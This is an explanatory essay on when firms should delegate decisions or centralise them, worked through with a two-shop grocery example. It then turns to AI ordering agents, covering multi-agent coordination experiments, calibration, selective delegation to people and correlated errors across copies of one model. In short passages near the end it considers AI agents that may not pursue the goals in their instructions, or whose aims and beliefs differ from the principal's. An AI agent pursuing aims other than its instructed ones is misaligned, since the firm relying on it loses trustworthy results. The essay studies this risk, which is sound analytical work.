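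Alonso and colleagues find that decentralisation does better when the need for coordination is small enough, and at any level of need if λ is no more than 17/28, or about 0.61. Central control does better only when coordination is important and managers strongly favour their own divisions. If the managers of the two shops care only about their own shops, central control does better when k is above about 0.4.

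Volatility by itself does not change which structure is better in this model, because the losses under both are proportional to the variance. With k = 0.8, central control would cost the chain 2.1 a day in the quiet week and 23.7 in the volatile week, compared with 2.3 and 25.0 under decentralisation. If gathering reports also cost head office 5 a day, decentralisation would be better in both weeks. The managers do much better here than the shops that lost 53.3 in the table, because they talk to each other and each bears half the cost of repacking the lorry.

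Heikki Rantakari independently developed a similar model for divisions that differ in how much they need to coordinate. According to Alonso and colleagues, the best arrangement in his model may be to give one division all the decision rights.

### Reducing the need to coordinate

A firm can also change how much its units depend on one another. *Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility* (Rantakari 2010; journal version 2013) models a firm that chooses three things together: who decides, how tightly to integrate operations, and how much of each manager's pay depends on the other division's profit. Tighter integration saves money, for instance through shared factories or distribution, but makes mismatched actions more expensive. Managers must also make an effort to learn about their local conditions.

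The results broadly support what management writers had long said. Firms in volatile settings do best with loosely integrated operations, decentralised decisions and pay based mainly on each division's own performance. Stable settings favour tight integration, usually central decisions, and pay that depends more on the whole firm's performance.

In the model, though, volatility leads to decentralisation only indirectly. It makes restraining local responses more expensive, so the firm connects its operations more loosely, and loosely connected operations are better run locally. A firm that responded to volatility only by decentralising its decisions would perform worse.

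Suppose the chain in the two-shop example saves 10 a day by sharing a lorry instead of sending each shop its own van, and that k is 0.8 with the lorry and zero with the vans. In the quiet week the lorry is worth having, because even shops that follow their own shocks lose only 4.8 by sharing it. In the volatile week the chain loses 25.5 if head office sets both orders, and 53.3 if the shops set their own orders but still share the lorry. If the shops set their own orders and use vans, the chain gives up the saving of 10 but loses nothing else, because each shop can match its own shock.

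Pay affects both how much managers learn and how they use what they learn. A manager whose pay depends on his own division has a strong reason to study its market, but he will use what he learns with too little regard for the other division. Firm-wide pay gives him less reason to study his market but more reason to consider the other division. Central control needs less firm-wide pay because head office makes the decisions. Rantakari cites the engineering company Brown-Boveri, which tried to rationalise its production in the 1970s while still judging division managers in Germany and France on their own short-term results. They had little reason to help their Italian colleagues, and the plan failed.

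Rantakari's model separates volatility from decentralisation unusually sharply because it assumes that the cost of local information rises in proportion to the variance. If the cost rose less than proportionally, volatility would favour decentralisation directly. The pattern can also break down when strong incentives are expensive to provide. Decentralisation may then suit firms with very tight or very loose integration, while central control suits those in between.

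### When head office can see some shocks itself

In these coordination models, head office learns about local shocks only from managers, but real head offices also have their own data. *Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2021) therefore assumes that a general manager discovers a local shock for herself with probability *q*. If she does, she adapts to it fully and tells everyone else what to expect. Otherwise, she sticks to the usual action.

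A department manager always sees the shock, but her message telling other departments what she is doing gets through only with probability *p*. When it doesn't, they prepare for her usual action and the departments get in each other's way. Knowing this, she adjusts somewhat less to the shock, even when she wants what is best for the whole firm.

For such a manager, the loss from delegation is σ² × x/(1 + x), where *x* is the coordination need multiplied by the chance that a message fails. The loss from central control is σ² × (1 − q), where *q* is the share of shocks the general manager discovers. Suppose the general manager discovers six shocks in ten and half of the department manager's messages fail. With a coordination need of 0.5, the loss is 0.2σ² under delegation and 0.4σ² under central control. With a coordination need of 4, the loss under delegation rises to 0.67σ², while the loss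 under central control doesn't change.

The losses from poor adaptation and poor coordination both grow in proportion to the variance, as they do in Alonso and colleagues' model. Volatility can change the choice here because another cost doesn't grow with it. Some tasks, such as training, may be cheaper to run centrally, while others are cheaper for a department to handle along with its other work. In calm conditions, this cost difference can determine who does each task. As volatility increases, the losses come to outweigh the cost difference, and it is then better to give control to the department manager if the need for coordination is low and to the general manager if it is high.

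The model also separates volatility from the information gap between the general manager and the departments. If shocks become harder for the general manager to discover, so that *q* falls, delegation becomes more attractive however much the departments must coordinate. But if shocks become larger without becoming harder to discover, whether delegation becomes more attractive depends on how much coordination the departments need.

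### Evidence from a Japanese retailer

Dessein and colleagues tested these predictions at one of the world's largest retailers, in the twelve general merchandise stores of a single Tokyo sales region. A typical store had about 480 employees. Each department, such as fish, cosmetics or menswear, had one manager, who reported to the store manager. All 189 department managers filled in a questionnaire, and 168 gave answers complete enough to use. The managers all worked under the same regional headquarters and pay scheme, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between firms.

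The study measured a manager's authority by counting how many of fifteen tasks her job included, such as pricing, ordering, marketing and training. The average was 11.3 in an earlier version of the study (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2019). Managers rated from 1 to 7 how important smooth coordination with other departments was to their work, and how unpredictable local demand was. For about 130 departments that sell goods, the researchers also calculated how far monthly sales differed from plan over two years.

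On average, volatility had no statistically significant relationship with the number of tasks a manager held, but the relationship varied with coordination need. Each extra point of demand uncertainty went with 0.74 more tasks among managers who rated their coordination need at 4, which was low for this group, and 0.26 fewer among those who rated it at 7. From low to high uncertainty, the number of tasks rose by about 28% where coordination need was low and fell by about 10% where it was high. The measure based on sales plans showed a similar pattern.

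These estimates imply that more volatility went with more delegation unless managers rated the need for coordination above about 6.2 out of 7, or close to essential, in which case it went with more central control. Departmental averages ran from 4 to 6.33, so only the top of the observed range was above that threshold.

#### Which tasks moved

Dessein and colleagues also classed five of the 15 tasks as needing a lot of coordination (marketing, customer service, e-commerce, IT and property management). Among departments with a high need for coordination, those facing more volatility controlled fewer of these five tasks (0.23 fewer for each point of uncertainty) and slightly more of the other ten (0.07 more). Ordering was among the ten, so these figures offer little support for taking routine orders away from departments in volatile times.

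The way the study sorted tasks weakens part of this evidence. Managers rated how much discretion they had on each task when coordinating with their peers, and the five tasks with the lowest average scores became the coordination-intensive group. A task outside a manager's job scored zero, so tasks that stores seldom delegated would tend to land in this group whether or not they needed much coordination, making the group look more centralised. The opposite effects of volatility on the two groups are harder to explain this way.

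#### Other explanations and limits

Lack of time does not seem to explain the result. The researchers used the number of staff a manager supervised as a proxy for time pressure. If busy managers were simply handing tasks back when conditions became hectic, volatility should have reduced delegation more among those with many subordinates, but it did not. The main pattern also held when the study compared managers within the same store or type of department, and when it accounted for personality traits such as agreeableness and willingness to take risks.

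The results also supported the prediction about the information gap. Managers had more tasks when they were more experienced than their immediate superior, who would presumably find the managers' local conditions harder to judge. This was true whether the need for coordination was high or low.

All of this evidence describes how one retailer assigned work. The study did not vary volatility or authority experimentally, or test whether stores performed better when they followed the predicted pattern. The twelve stores also held daily meetings to coordinate their departments, which other retailers may not do. Managers' ratings of demand uncertainty had almost no correlation with how far their sales strayed from plan. The two measures may capture different sides of volatility, which would make it reassuring that both gave the same result, but the low correlation leaves some doubt about what the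 survey answers measured.

Central control here also meant control within the store, by people who worked a few minutes' walk from the department and could probably see more of a local shock than a distant head office could. A chain that moved the same decisions to headquarters might lose more information and benefit from central control less often.

### Why decentralised firms could still do better in a downturn

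The retailer study can be reconciled with the finding that decentralised manufacturers lost less in the Great Recession. On average, delegation at the retailer was also slightly greater when managers reported more uncertain demand, although the relationship was not statistically significant. Uncertainty went with more central control only among the managers with the greatest need to coordinate, and a comparison of average firms could easily miss such a group.

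The two studies also treat turbulence differently. Dessein and colleagues point out that in the recession study's model, turbulence amounts to a wider information gap, which favours delegation however much coordination is needed. They instead measure turbulence by how unpredictable local sales were.

Marketing decisions can belong at different levels in different organizations. Local control over sales and marketing was part of the reason some manufacturing plants did better in the recession. In the Tokyo stores, marketing was among the tasks that moved away from department managers when volatility and the need for coordination were both high. A plausible but untested explanation is that a plant may have its own products and customers, while womenswear and kids' apparel share a building, its shoppers and its promotions. The recession study's indicators of coordination need would probably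 not have detected this difference, because they provide little information about individual decisions.

### Groups of AI agents

A chain could give every shop its own AI agent or let one agent set all the orders. Part of the economists' case for central control looks weaker with AI agents than with managers. Firms reward managers for their own unit's results partly to make them study its market, but that reward turns them against one another. An AI agent needs no bonus to read sales data, so head office can instruct every agent to minimise the whole chain's loss. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, managers who care equally about both divisions have no reason to exaggerate, and central and local control then perform equally well.

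That assumes the agents pursue the goal in their instructions, which Hadfield and Koh give reasons to doubt. Even if they do, each agent still has to tell the others what it is about to order. Dessein and colleagues show that imperfect communication alone can justify central control, even when everyone has the same aims. How well AI agents coordinate by exchanging messages is therefore a practical question that experiments can address.

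#### A comparison of five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In a centralised group, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among the others and combines their results. In a decentralised group, all the agents debate over several rounds and settle on a joint answer. In an independent group, the agents work without contact and the system then merges their outputs. A hybrid group is a centralised group whose members also send each other some messages directly.

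The study covered nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents. Single agents and groups had the same tools and instructions and a matched total computing budget, so the members of a group had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table gives the average share of tasks that a single agent completed, and how much higher or lower the groups scored relative to it.

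| Tasks in Kim and colleagues | Single agent | Centralised group | Decentralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Centralised groups did better on financial analysis and software, and decentralised groups did better on the other three sets of tasks, so neither was generally better. The type of task mattered far more than how the group was organised. The software tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so the small gap there between the two kinds of group may be due to chance. On a sixth set, of command-line tasks, centralised groups scored 0.278 and single agents scored 0.344.

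Records of the agents' actions help explain the range. In financial analysis, one agent could examine regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The group used up its budget on messages.

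These planning results partly fit the economists' account. Separate agents did badly where actions depended heavily on one another, but adding a central coordinator did not solve the problem. A single agent with all the information did best. Head office in the economic models is more like that single agent than like a coordinator, because it chooses every action itself. A grocery chain whose shops depend closely on each other might therefore do better with one agent that reads every shop's data than with a head-office agent supervising a separate agent for each shop. A single agent might struggle to take in data from hundreds of shops, but these experiments did not test that limit.

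#### Errors and the cost of coordinating

Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. They attribute the lower figure for centralised groups to the orchestrator, which checks work before passing it on. Taken at face value, these figures would be a strong argument for central control wherever one bad order can disrupt several shops.

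These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, based on the agents' records. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also had no statistically significant relationship with performance once the analysis accounted for the other measures of coordination. The evidence therefore doesn't show that groups with an orchestrator make a quarter as many mistakes, though an orchestrator may well catch some. If all the agents run on the same model, the orchestrator may also share the error it is supposed to catch.

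Coordination also took a lot of computing under central control. Centralised groups used 285% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than a single agent. Decentralised groups used 263% more and hybrids 515% more. In the two-shop example, head office pays a fixed 5 for its reports however much it uses them, but the computing needed to coordinate AI agents depends on how many there are and how often they communicate.

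The experiments used small groups, and costs may behave differently in large ones. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications together. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the group grew to around eight, then rose again, while the total kept growing. A chain with hundreds of shops could not afford to have every agent consult every other, but it could let agents consult only those on the same lorry route.

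#### How far the results carry over

Kim and colleagues used their data to predict which arrangement would do best, and were right for 87% of the combinations they had held back. Their formula predicted actual scores much less well, explaining a little over a third of the variation. In one of its clearer patterns, groups stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The study used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% threshold holds for stronger models, fewer tasks will benefit from a group of either kind.

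The study's groups also divide decisions differently from a chain of shops. Its decentralised agents debate until they agree on one answer to one problem. Shop agents would each make their own decision, using information the others lack, and the chain would bear the cost if those decisions clashed. A test of whether volatility favours central control among AI agents would have to give each agent its own local shock, and vary the size of the shocks and the cost of mismatched orders separately.

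## What AI agents know when conditions change

The case for delegating in a volatile week assumes that the manager sees θ, the day's local shock, and that head office does not. Both assumptions are in doubt when an AI agent replaces the manager. The agent learns about the shop from data that head office could usually read too. After conditions change, that data may no longer describe the shop, so the agent's estimate can be worst in the weeks when adapting matters most.

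### Data that head office can also read

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning was infeasible because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and the people who have it cannot pass it all on. Some of this knowledge is tacit, so people can use it but struggle to put it into words. A shop manager, for example, may sense from the mood of the morning's customers that the day will be slow, but be unable to explain why in a report. AI agents, by contrast, can send one another information almost instantly, as Hadfield and Koh point out.

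Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI will tend to move decisions to the centre. They mean AI that could do all the cognitive work people do, well beyond ordering software. In their model, whoever owns an asset controls how the firm uses it, and each party decides in advance how much effort to put into making it productive. As long as only a shop's manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm does best if she also owns the shop. Ownership gives her more reason to learn her customers' tastes, while head office gains nothing from owning a shop it cannot run without her.

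Once AI turns that knowledge into data, head office can own both. The choice then depends on how much coordination is worth and how many shops head office can keep track of. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from the centre raises the return on effort, and α the share of that return a manager could get by herself. With *N* shops, of which head office can process *K*, central ownership is certain to be better if

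λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 shops with α = 0.2, coordination must multiply returns by more than 6 if head office can follow only 20 shops. If software lets it follow all 100, the threshold drops to 1.2. (Central ownership may still be better below the threshold, but the model no longer guarantees it.)

Retailers were moving decisions from stores to central systems long before current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a headquarters system that told each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that automatically generated each store's replenishment orders.

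Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising concentration. For example, the four largest retailers' share of American sales grew from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence, because a large chain can still let its stores decide what to order.

If a shop's AI agent reads the sales feed, the weather and the events calendar, an agent at head office can read them too and will reach the same estimate. Giving every shop its own agent therefore does not bring local knowledge into the decision. That knowledge has to come from somebody in the shop who knows something the data omit.

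### What the data leave out

If an unbiased AI agent can predict a share *r* of the variance σ² in the local shock from its data, it loses (1 − r)σ² a day, whether it runs in the shop or at head office. The manager, who sees the whole shock but has a bias of 2 crates, loses 4 a day. In a quiet week (L = 3), the variance is 3, so the agent does better even if its data explain none of it. In a volatile week (L = 10), the variance is 33.3, and the agent does better only if its data explain more than 88% of it.

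Volatility could also lower *r*. Data that explain 95% of the variance in a normal week may explain 60% in a week when most of the variance comes from roadworks and a street festival that nobody entered in the calendar. The agent's loss would then be 13.3, more than three times the manager's.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept much of this. They list signals that people still perceive better than machines, and the "long tail" of rare situations with little data to learn from. They expect both to shrink as AI improves. Until then, they add, local decisions may be better during turbulence, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. They support this with the performance of small companies after recessions and during the pandemic, but that evidence has little bearing on who decides inside a firm. The recession study of plant managers is more relevant.

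Contextual information has helped professionals even when a good AI prediction was available. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information about a case, but that giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

A different reply is that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters often holds the hard-to-explain skills, such as marketing and managing a supply chain, while a manual already codifies many of the local decisions. AI could give a single restaurant owner the demand forecasting that once took a large company's resources. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, though they think central control still works better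 where shops depend heavily on one another. Neither side has data that settle the matter, and the answer probably differs by task. A sales feed contains most of the information needed to order milk, but deciding what to stock for a local festival may take a lot of knowledge that the feed lacks.

Even complete data about the shop would leave out some of what its owner wants. A post on the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, introducing a 2026 paper by McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin, argues that AI agents move Hayek's problem into the relationship between the agent and the person who delegates to it. People often discover what they want only after seeing a result they dislike. The post's example is a household whose agent buys electricity and charges the car overnight. In the paper's system, each device bids for power according to its owner's stated preferences, and a local market sets the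 price. The devices make the decisions, so no central computer needs a family's reasons for wanting a full battery by six in the morning.

### When the estimate itself gets worse

So far the agent has missed part of the shock but observed the rest accurately. A more realistic agent estimates θ with an error that averages zero, is unrelated to θ and has variance s². If the agent also has a bias of *b* and acts on its raw estimate, its order misses the ideal by the bias plus the error, and its average loss is b² + s².

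In the volatile week, L = 10 and b = 2. Suppose that a change in the neighbourhood, such as a new bus route, has raised the agent's error variance from 4 to 40. The shocks are no larger and the agent's bias is still small, but it now estimates the shocks less accurately. If it acts on its raw estimate, it loses 4 + 40 = 44 a day, while the standing order loses 33.3, so delegation is now the worse choice.

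An agent that allows for the error can do much better. The standard correction is to multiply the estimate by σ²/(σ² + s²), which here is 0.45. If the estimate is 9 extra crates, the agent treats it as about 4. Its loss becomes

b² + σ²s²/(σ² + s²) = 4 + 18.2 = 22.2,

so delegation is again better than the standing order. The estimate is as poor as before, and the only difference is that the agent relies on it less.

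The table shows the results when the agent makes this correction using the wrong value for its own error variance. The true value is 40 throughout.

| Error variance the agent assumes | Weight on its estimate | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (acts on the raw estimate) | 1.00 | 44.0 |
| 4 (correct before the change) | 0.89 | 36.3 |
| 40 (correct now) | 0.45 | 22.2 |
| 400 (ten times too high) | 0.08 | 32.6 |
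| Standing order, no agent | – | 33.3 |

An agent that still assumes the old error variance of 4 does worse than the standing order. One that overstates its error tenfold hardly responds to anything, but does slightly better than the standing order. The agent doesn't need an exact figure, because delegation is better than the standing order for any assumed error variance between about 6 and 480. An agent that ignores its error is worth delegating to only while the true error variance is below about 29, while one that corrects for it properly is worth delegating to up to about 244. The usual case for delegation therefore reverses mostly because the error goes unrecognised, and much less because of the error itself.

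This correction pulls the order back towards the standing order, which helps only if the standing order is still a reasonable default. In the earlier supermarket example, demand fell from 100 crates to 60, but a 20-day average still put it at 92 four days later. Ordering 92 crates exceeds demand by 32, for a loss of 1,024. Multiplying the estimated change by 0.45 would raise the order to about 96 and the loss to about 1,320. After a regime change of this kind, staying closer to the standing order increases the loss.

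In inventory tests by Baek and colleagues, a language model ordering stock on its own sometimes mistook noise for a pattern. This is consistent with the model giving too much weight to a poor estimate, but the tests measured profit, not whether the model's confidence fell when its forecasts got worse.

### Confidence as a property of the delegate

A delegate is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is usually desirable, but *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) shows that a firm may sensibly prefer a miscalibrated delegate.

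In Espitia's model, an employee receives private information and makes a decision. The employee and the firm each have a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. The firm cannot change what the employee observes or wants, but it can choose among candidates who respond more or less strongly to the same observations. Espitia finds that the firm wants someone whose expected bias is the same whatever they observe. If the underlying bias is constant, like the shop manager's 2 crates, the firm wants someone well calibrated.

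Overconfidence helps when a delegate adapts too little, perhaps because change takes effort or they prefer the status quo. Suppose a delegate wants only 80% of the adjustment that head office wants, and the error variance of their estimate is 40. If they treat the error variance as about 25, they put more weight on the estimate, and the two faults cancel exactly. If the delegate instead overreacts, the firm would want someone underconfident. But Espitia notes that if the right delegate would be so underconfident that they barely respond, the firm may as well keep the decision, because it gains from delegating only when somebody uses the information.

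Faults that cancel in one set of conditions may not cancel in another. If the error variance rose from 40 to 200 and the delegate still assumed 25, the loss would be about 51 a day, well above the standing order's 33.3. This could matter for language models that anchor on the average, as several did in inventory experiments. A chain that picked the model with the best results in a stable test period might be picking one whose timidity and overconfidence happened to cancel in that period.

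### Why it is hard to trust an agent with everything

Head office could look beyond a good record on daily orders and ask whether it should be willing to hand the agent any decision, whatever it concerns. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that would require when the principal is unsure what the agent believes.

They start with an agent that has the principal's goals and differs only in its beliefs. Building on earlier work by Dorst and others, they show that the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that, whatever the quantity *X* and the threshold *t*, if she learns that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect the same:

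E[X | the agent expects X ≥ t] ≥ t.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every quantity and every threshold. Suppose head office knows that the agent is slow to notice falls in demand. If head office hears that the agent expects demand of at least 92 crates a day, it will expect fewer than 92, and the condition fails. Even if the agent is excellent on everything else, a decision could depend on this weakness, such as whether to sign a contract for 92 crates a day, and head office would do better to make that decision itself. A regime change tends to create such weaknesses, because an agent trained on the old conditions is likely to be wrong in predictable ways.

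If the agent may also have different goals, the requirement is stricter and comes close to perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would prefer one option to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must have the same preference.

Delegating one type of decision requires far less. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a principal who thinks the chance of rain is 50% and an agent whose forecasts are far too cautious, putting the chance at 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. The principal will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys only when it is going to rain, which is ideal. At 0.9, it never buys, so it misses a sure gain when rain is coming, but she wouldn't buy at that price without the agent either. At every price, she does at least as well by delegating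 as by deciding herself, even though she would often disagree with the agent if she knew its beliefs.

The framework also accounts for an agent's "reach", meaning the options it has that the principal lacks. A more capable agent faces different decisions as well as handling the same ones better, so the principal has to compare her results on the decisions she would face with the agent's results on the decisions it would face. An ordering agent that can also negotiate with suppliers might find a better deal in a shortage, or commit the chain to a bad one. For the same reason, an agent's record from ordinary weeks is a weaker guide to a week with a different mix of decisions.

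### Selective delegation

If an agent is reliable on some days and not on others, the chain can let it order when it is confident and have a manager order on the other days. Suppose the agent's error variance is 4 on good days and 40 on bad ones, and its bias is 2. The manager would lose 4 from her own bias on any day, and the time she spends looking into each order would add 10, for a total loss of 14 per order.

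| Arrangement (average daily cost) | One bad day in five | Three bad days in five |
|---|---|---|
| Manager always orders | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Agent always orders, using the correct error variance each day | 10.5 | 16.3 |
| Agent orders on good days, manager on bad days | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Agent always orders, using the good-day error variance | 13.3 | 24.8 |

Selective delegation is the cheapest arrangement in both columns, but only if the agent recognises its bad days. If it doesn't, no cases reach the manager and the chain gets the results in the bottom row. Those are slightly better than having the manager do everything when there are few bad days, but much worse when there are many. The manager's workload also triples between the two columns, and she may be short of time in a week with many bad days.

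#### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this arrangement. The researchers paid people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had first calibrated these probabilities by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

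In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability every time. When the AI was unsure, people improved considerably on its judgments. At a probability of 50%, the AI alone could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers therefore designed a policy in which the AI decides those cases alone and people decide the rest.

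The second stage tested this policy and several others on new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Who decides, in Agarwal and colleagues | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
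| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Selective delegation beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and AI-assisted people by 2.6, both statistically significant differences. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from sending each case to the right decision-maker. Delegation also cut the time people spent per statement from 45 seconds when they decided everything to about 20, averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided.

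People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight. People also make errors they don't recognise, so sending a case to a person does not remove that problem.

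#### A newer model

An August 2026 revision of the study estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that year. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The policy's advantage over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4, because people would be barely better than the AI on most of the cases they received. Giving people the final decision on every statement would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%.

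These figures combine the new model's answers with people's responses to the old one in 2024, so they are predictions that no experiment has yet tested. The 86.4% is probably too low, because the researchers examined 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the database and judged that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label.

How a system obtains the AI's confidence also matters. The original experiment calculated it from the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next output. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state a probability, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, barely above the 66% from calling every statement true. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol do not readily provide word probabilities, so a company that uses one may have to rely on stated confidence, which often seems to be rounded.

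#### Calibration after a change

The experiment supports selective delegation in stable conditions with a calibrated AI. It doesn't test volatility, and the researchers removed statements whose truth changes over time, such as those that mention a person's age.

They argue that calibration is a modest requirement, since anyone with an AI's past predictions and their outcomes can recalibrate it, and can do so again if conditions change slowly. A sudden change leaves no time for this. Their database held 41,969 statements, about 210 for each of the 200 groups, while the shop across the road from the new supermarket had only four observations four days after the supermarket opened.

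A threshold set under the old conditions lets through the wrong cases until new outcomes arrive. Under selective delegation, a statement that the AI rates as 90% likely to be true is accepted without human review. If conditions changed so that only 60% of such statements were true, the policy would still accept them all unreviewed, even though people working without the AI were right 69% of the time across the whole set.

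A chain can limit this in two ways, though both take people's time. It could send orders to a person whenever recent forecast errors exceed their usual range or a manager reports a change nearby, however confident the agent appears. It could also have staff check a few confident orders at random, which would provide the outcomes needed to recalibrate the agent's confidence.

### Many shops and one model

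The losses calculated so far are for one shop. If a chain runs the same model in every shop, the copies are likely to make similar mistakes on the same day.

Suppose 100 shops each have an agent with an error variance of 40. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out across the chain, and the variance of the average error is 40/100 = 0.4. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is

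(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 it is 20.2, about fifty times larger. The typical error in the chain's total order rises from about 63 crates to about 450. If the warehouse holds 200 spare crates and the total error follows a bell curve, over-ordering would exhaust the spare stock about one day in three with correlated errors, compared with about one day in 1,300 with independent errors.

Adding more shops does not help, because the variance never falls below ρs², or 20. Using different models might help. If the chain divided its shops equally among four models with unrelated errors, the variance would fall to 5.2. But models that read the same sales feed and learned from similar text may well share mistakes. Both correlations are assumed for illustration, not measured.

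Correlation between agents' errors matters where shops share something, such as a warehouse. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because when every agent misjudges demand in the same way, no order stands out as one manager's mistaken order would beside her neighbours'. It does not change the average loss within each shop, which depends only on that shop's own error.

Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for consumers and sometimes misjudge what those consumers want. Prices would still reflect people's real preferences if each buyer were small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes were independent and averaged zero. But if many agents shared a bias towards certain marketplaces, prices could misrepresent what people want.

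Agents can also get in each other's way even when none of them is wrong. *Knowledge Problem* describes simulations by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of AI agents caused congestion that cut welfare by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the gains. The chain's shortage of bottled water in a heatwave is also a congestion problem.

Copying also has an advantage. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can spread an improvement to all its agents, whereas managers have to learn separately. If somebody spotted a new pattern in demand, head office could tell every agent about it within minutes.

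A person may be more likely than another copy of the model to spot an agent's error. In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgements without AI help correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones), so people and the model mostly went wrong on different statements. If a manager's and an agent's estimates each had an error variance of 40, and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, averaging the estimates would reduce the variance to 24. Averaging estimates from two copies of the agent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would reduce it only to 30.

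### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, the American property website, offers an older example of forecasting errors that did not cancel out. Its Zillow Offers programme bought, repaired and resold houses, so each purchase depended on a forecast of the price months later. In October 2021 the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a repair backlog and a shortage of workers and supplies. On 2 November it said it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

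In that announcement, the chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow had always known that its forecasts could be wrong, but it had overestimated their accuracy when buying houses. Buying thousands of houses also gave it less protection than if the forecast errors had been independent, because the houses were exposed to the same turn in the market.

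Zillow Offers was not an AI agent in the current sense, and the company's statements do not separate the forecasting software's errors from managers' decisions about how fast to expand. More cautious managers could have used the same forecasts and bought fewer houses.

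## What AI agents pursue and when they defer

An AI agent with perfect data could still order the wrong amount if it were pursuing something other than the chain's profit. The argument for delegating in a volatile week assumes that the delegate's bias is small and doesn't grow when conditions change. Head office can guess how a shop manager will behave from her pay, her habits and her hopes of promotion. An AI agent's aims come from its training and instructions, so its bias may not follow the same pattern as a manager's.

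### Pay, effort and careers

Much of the economics of delegation concerns effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find two times in three, while an idle one does so one time in three. Any other result is worth $500. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner earns $1,000 on average before wages. With a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, the miner works hard and the owner earns about $1,433 on average after paying the bonus.

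Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can in principle build AI agents that don't shirk, so an agent needs no bonus. A manager might order too much stock before a promotion review because her boss will notice empty shelves sooner than waste, but an AI agent would not.

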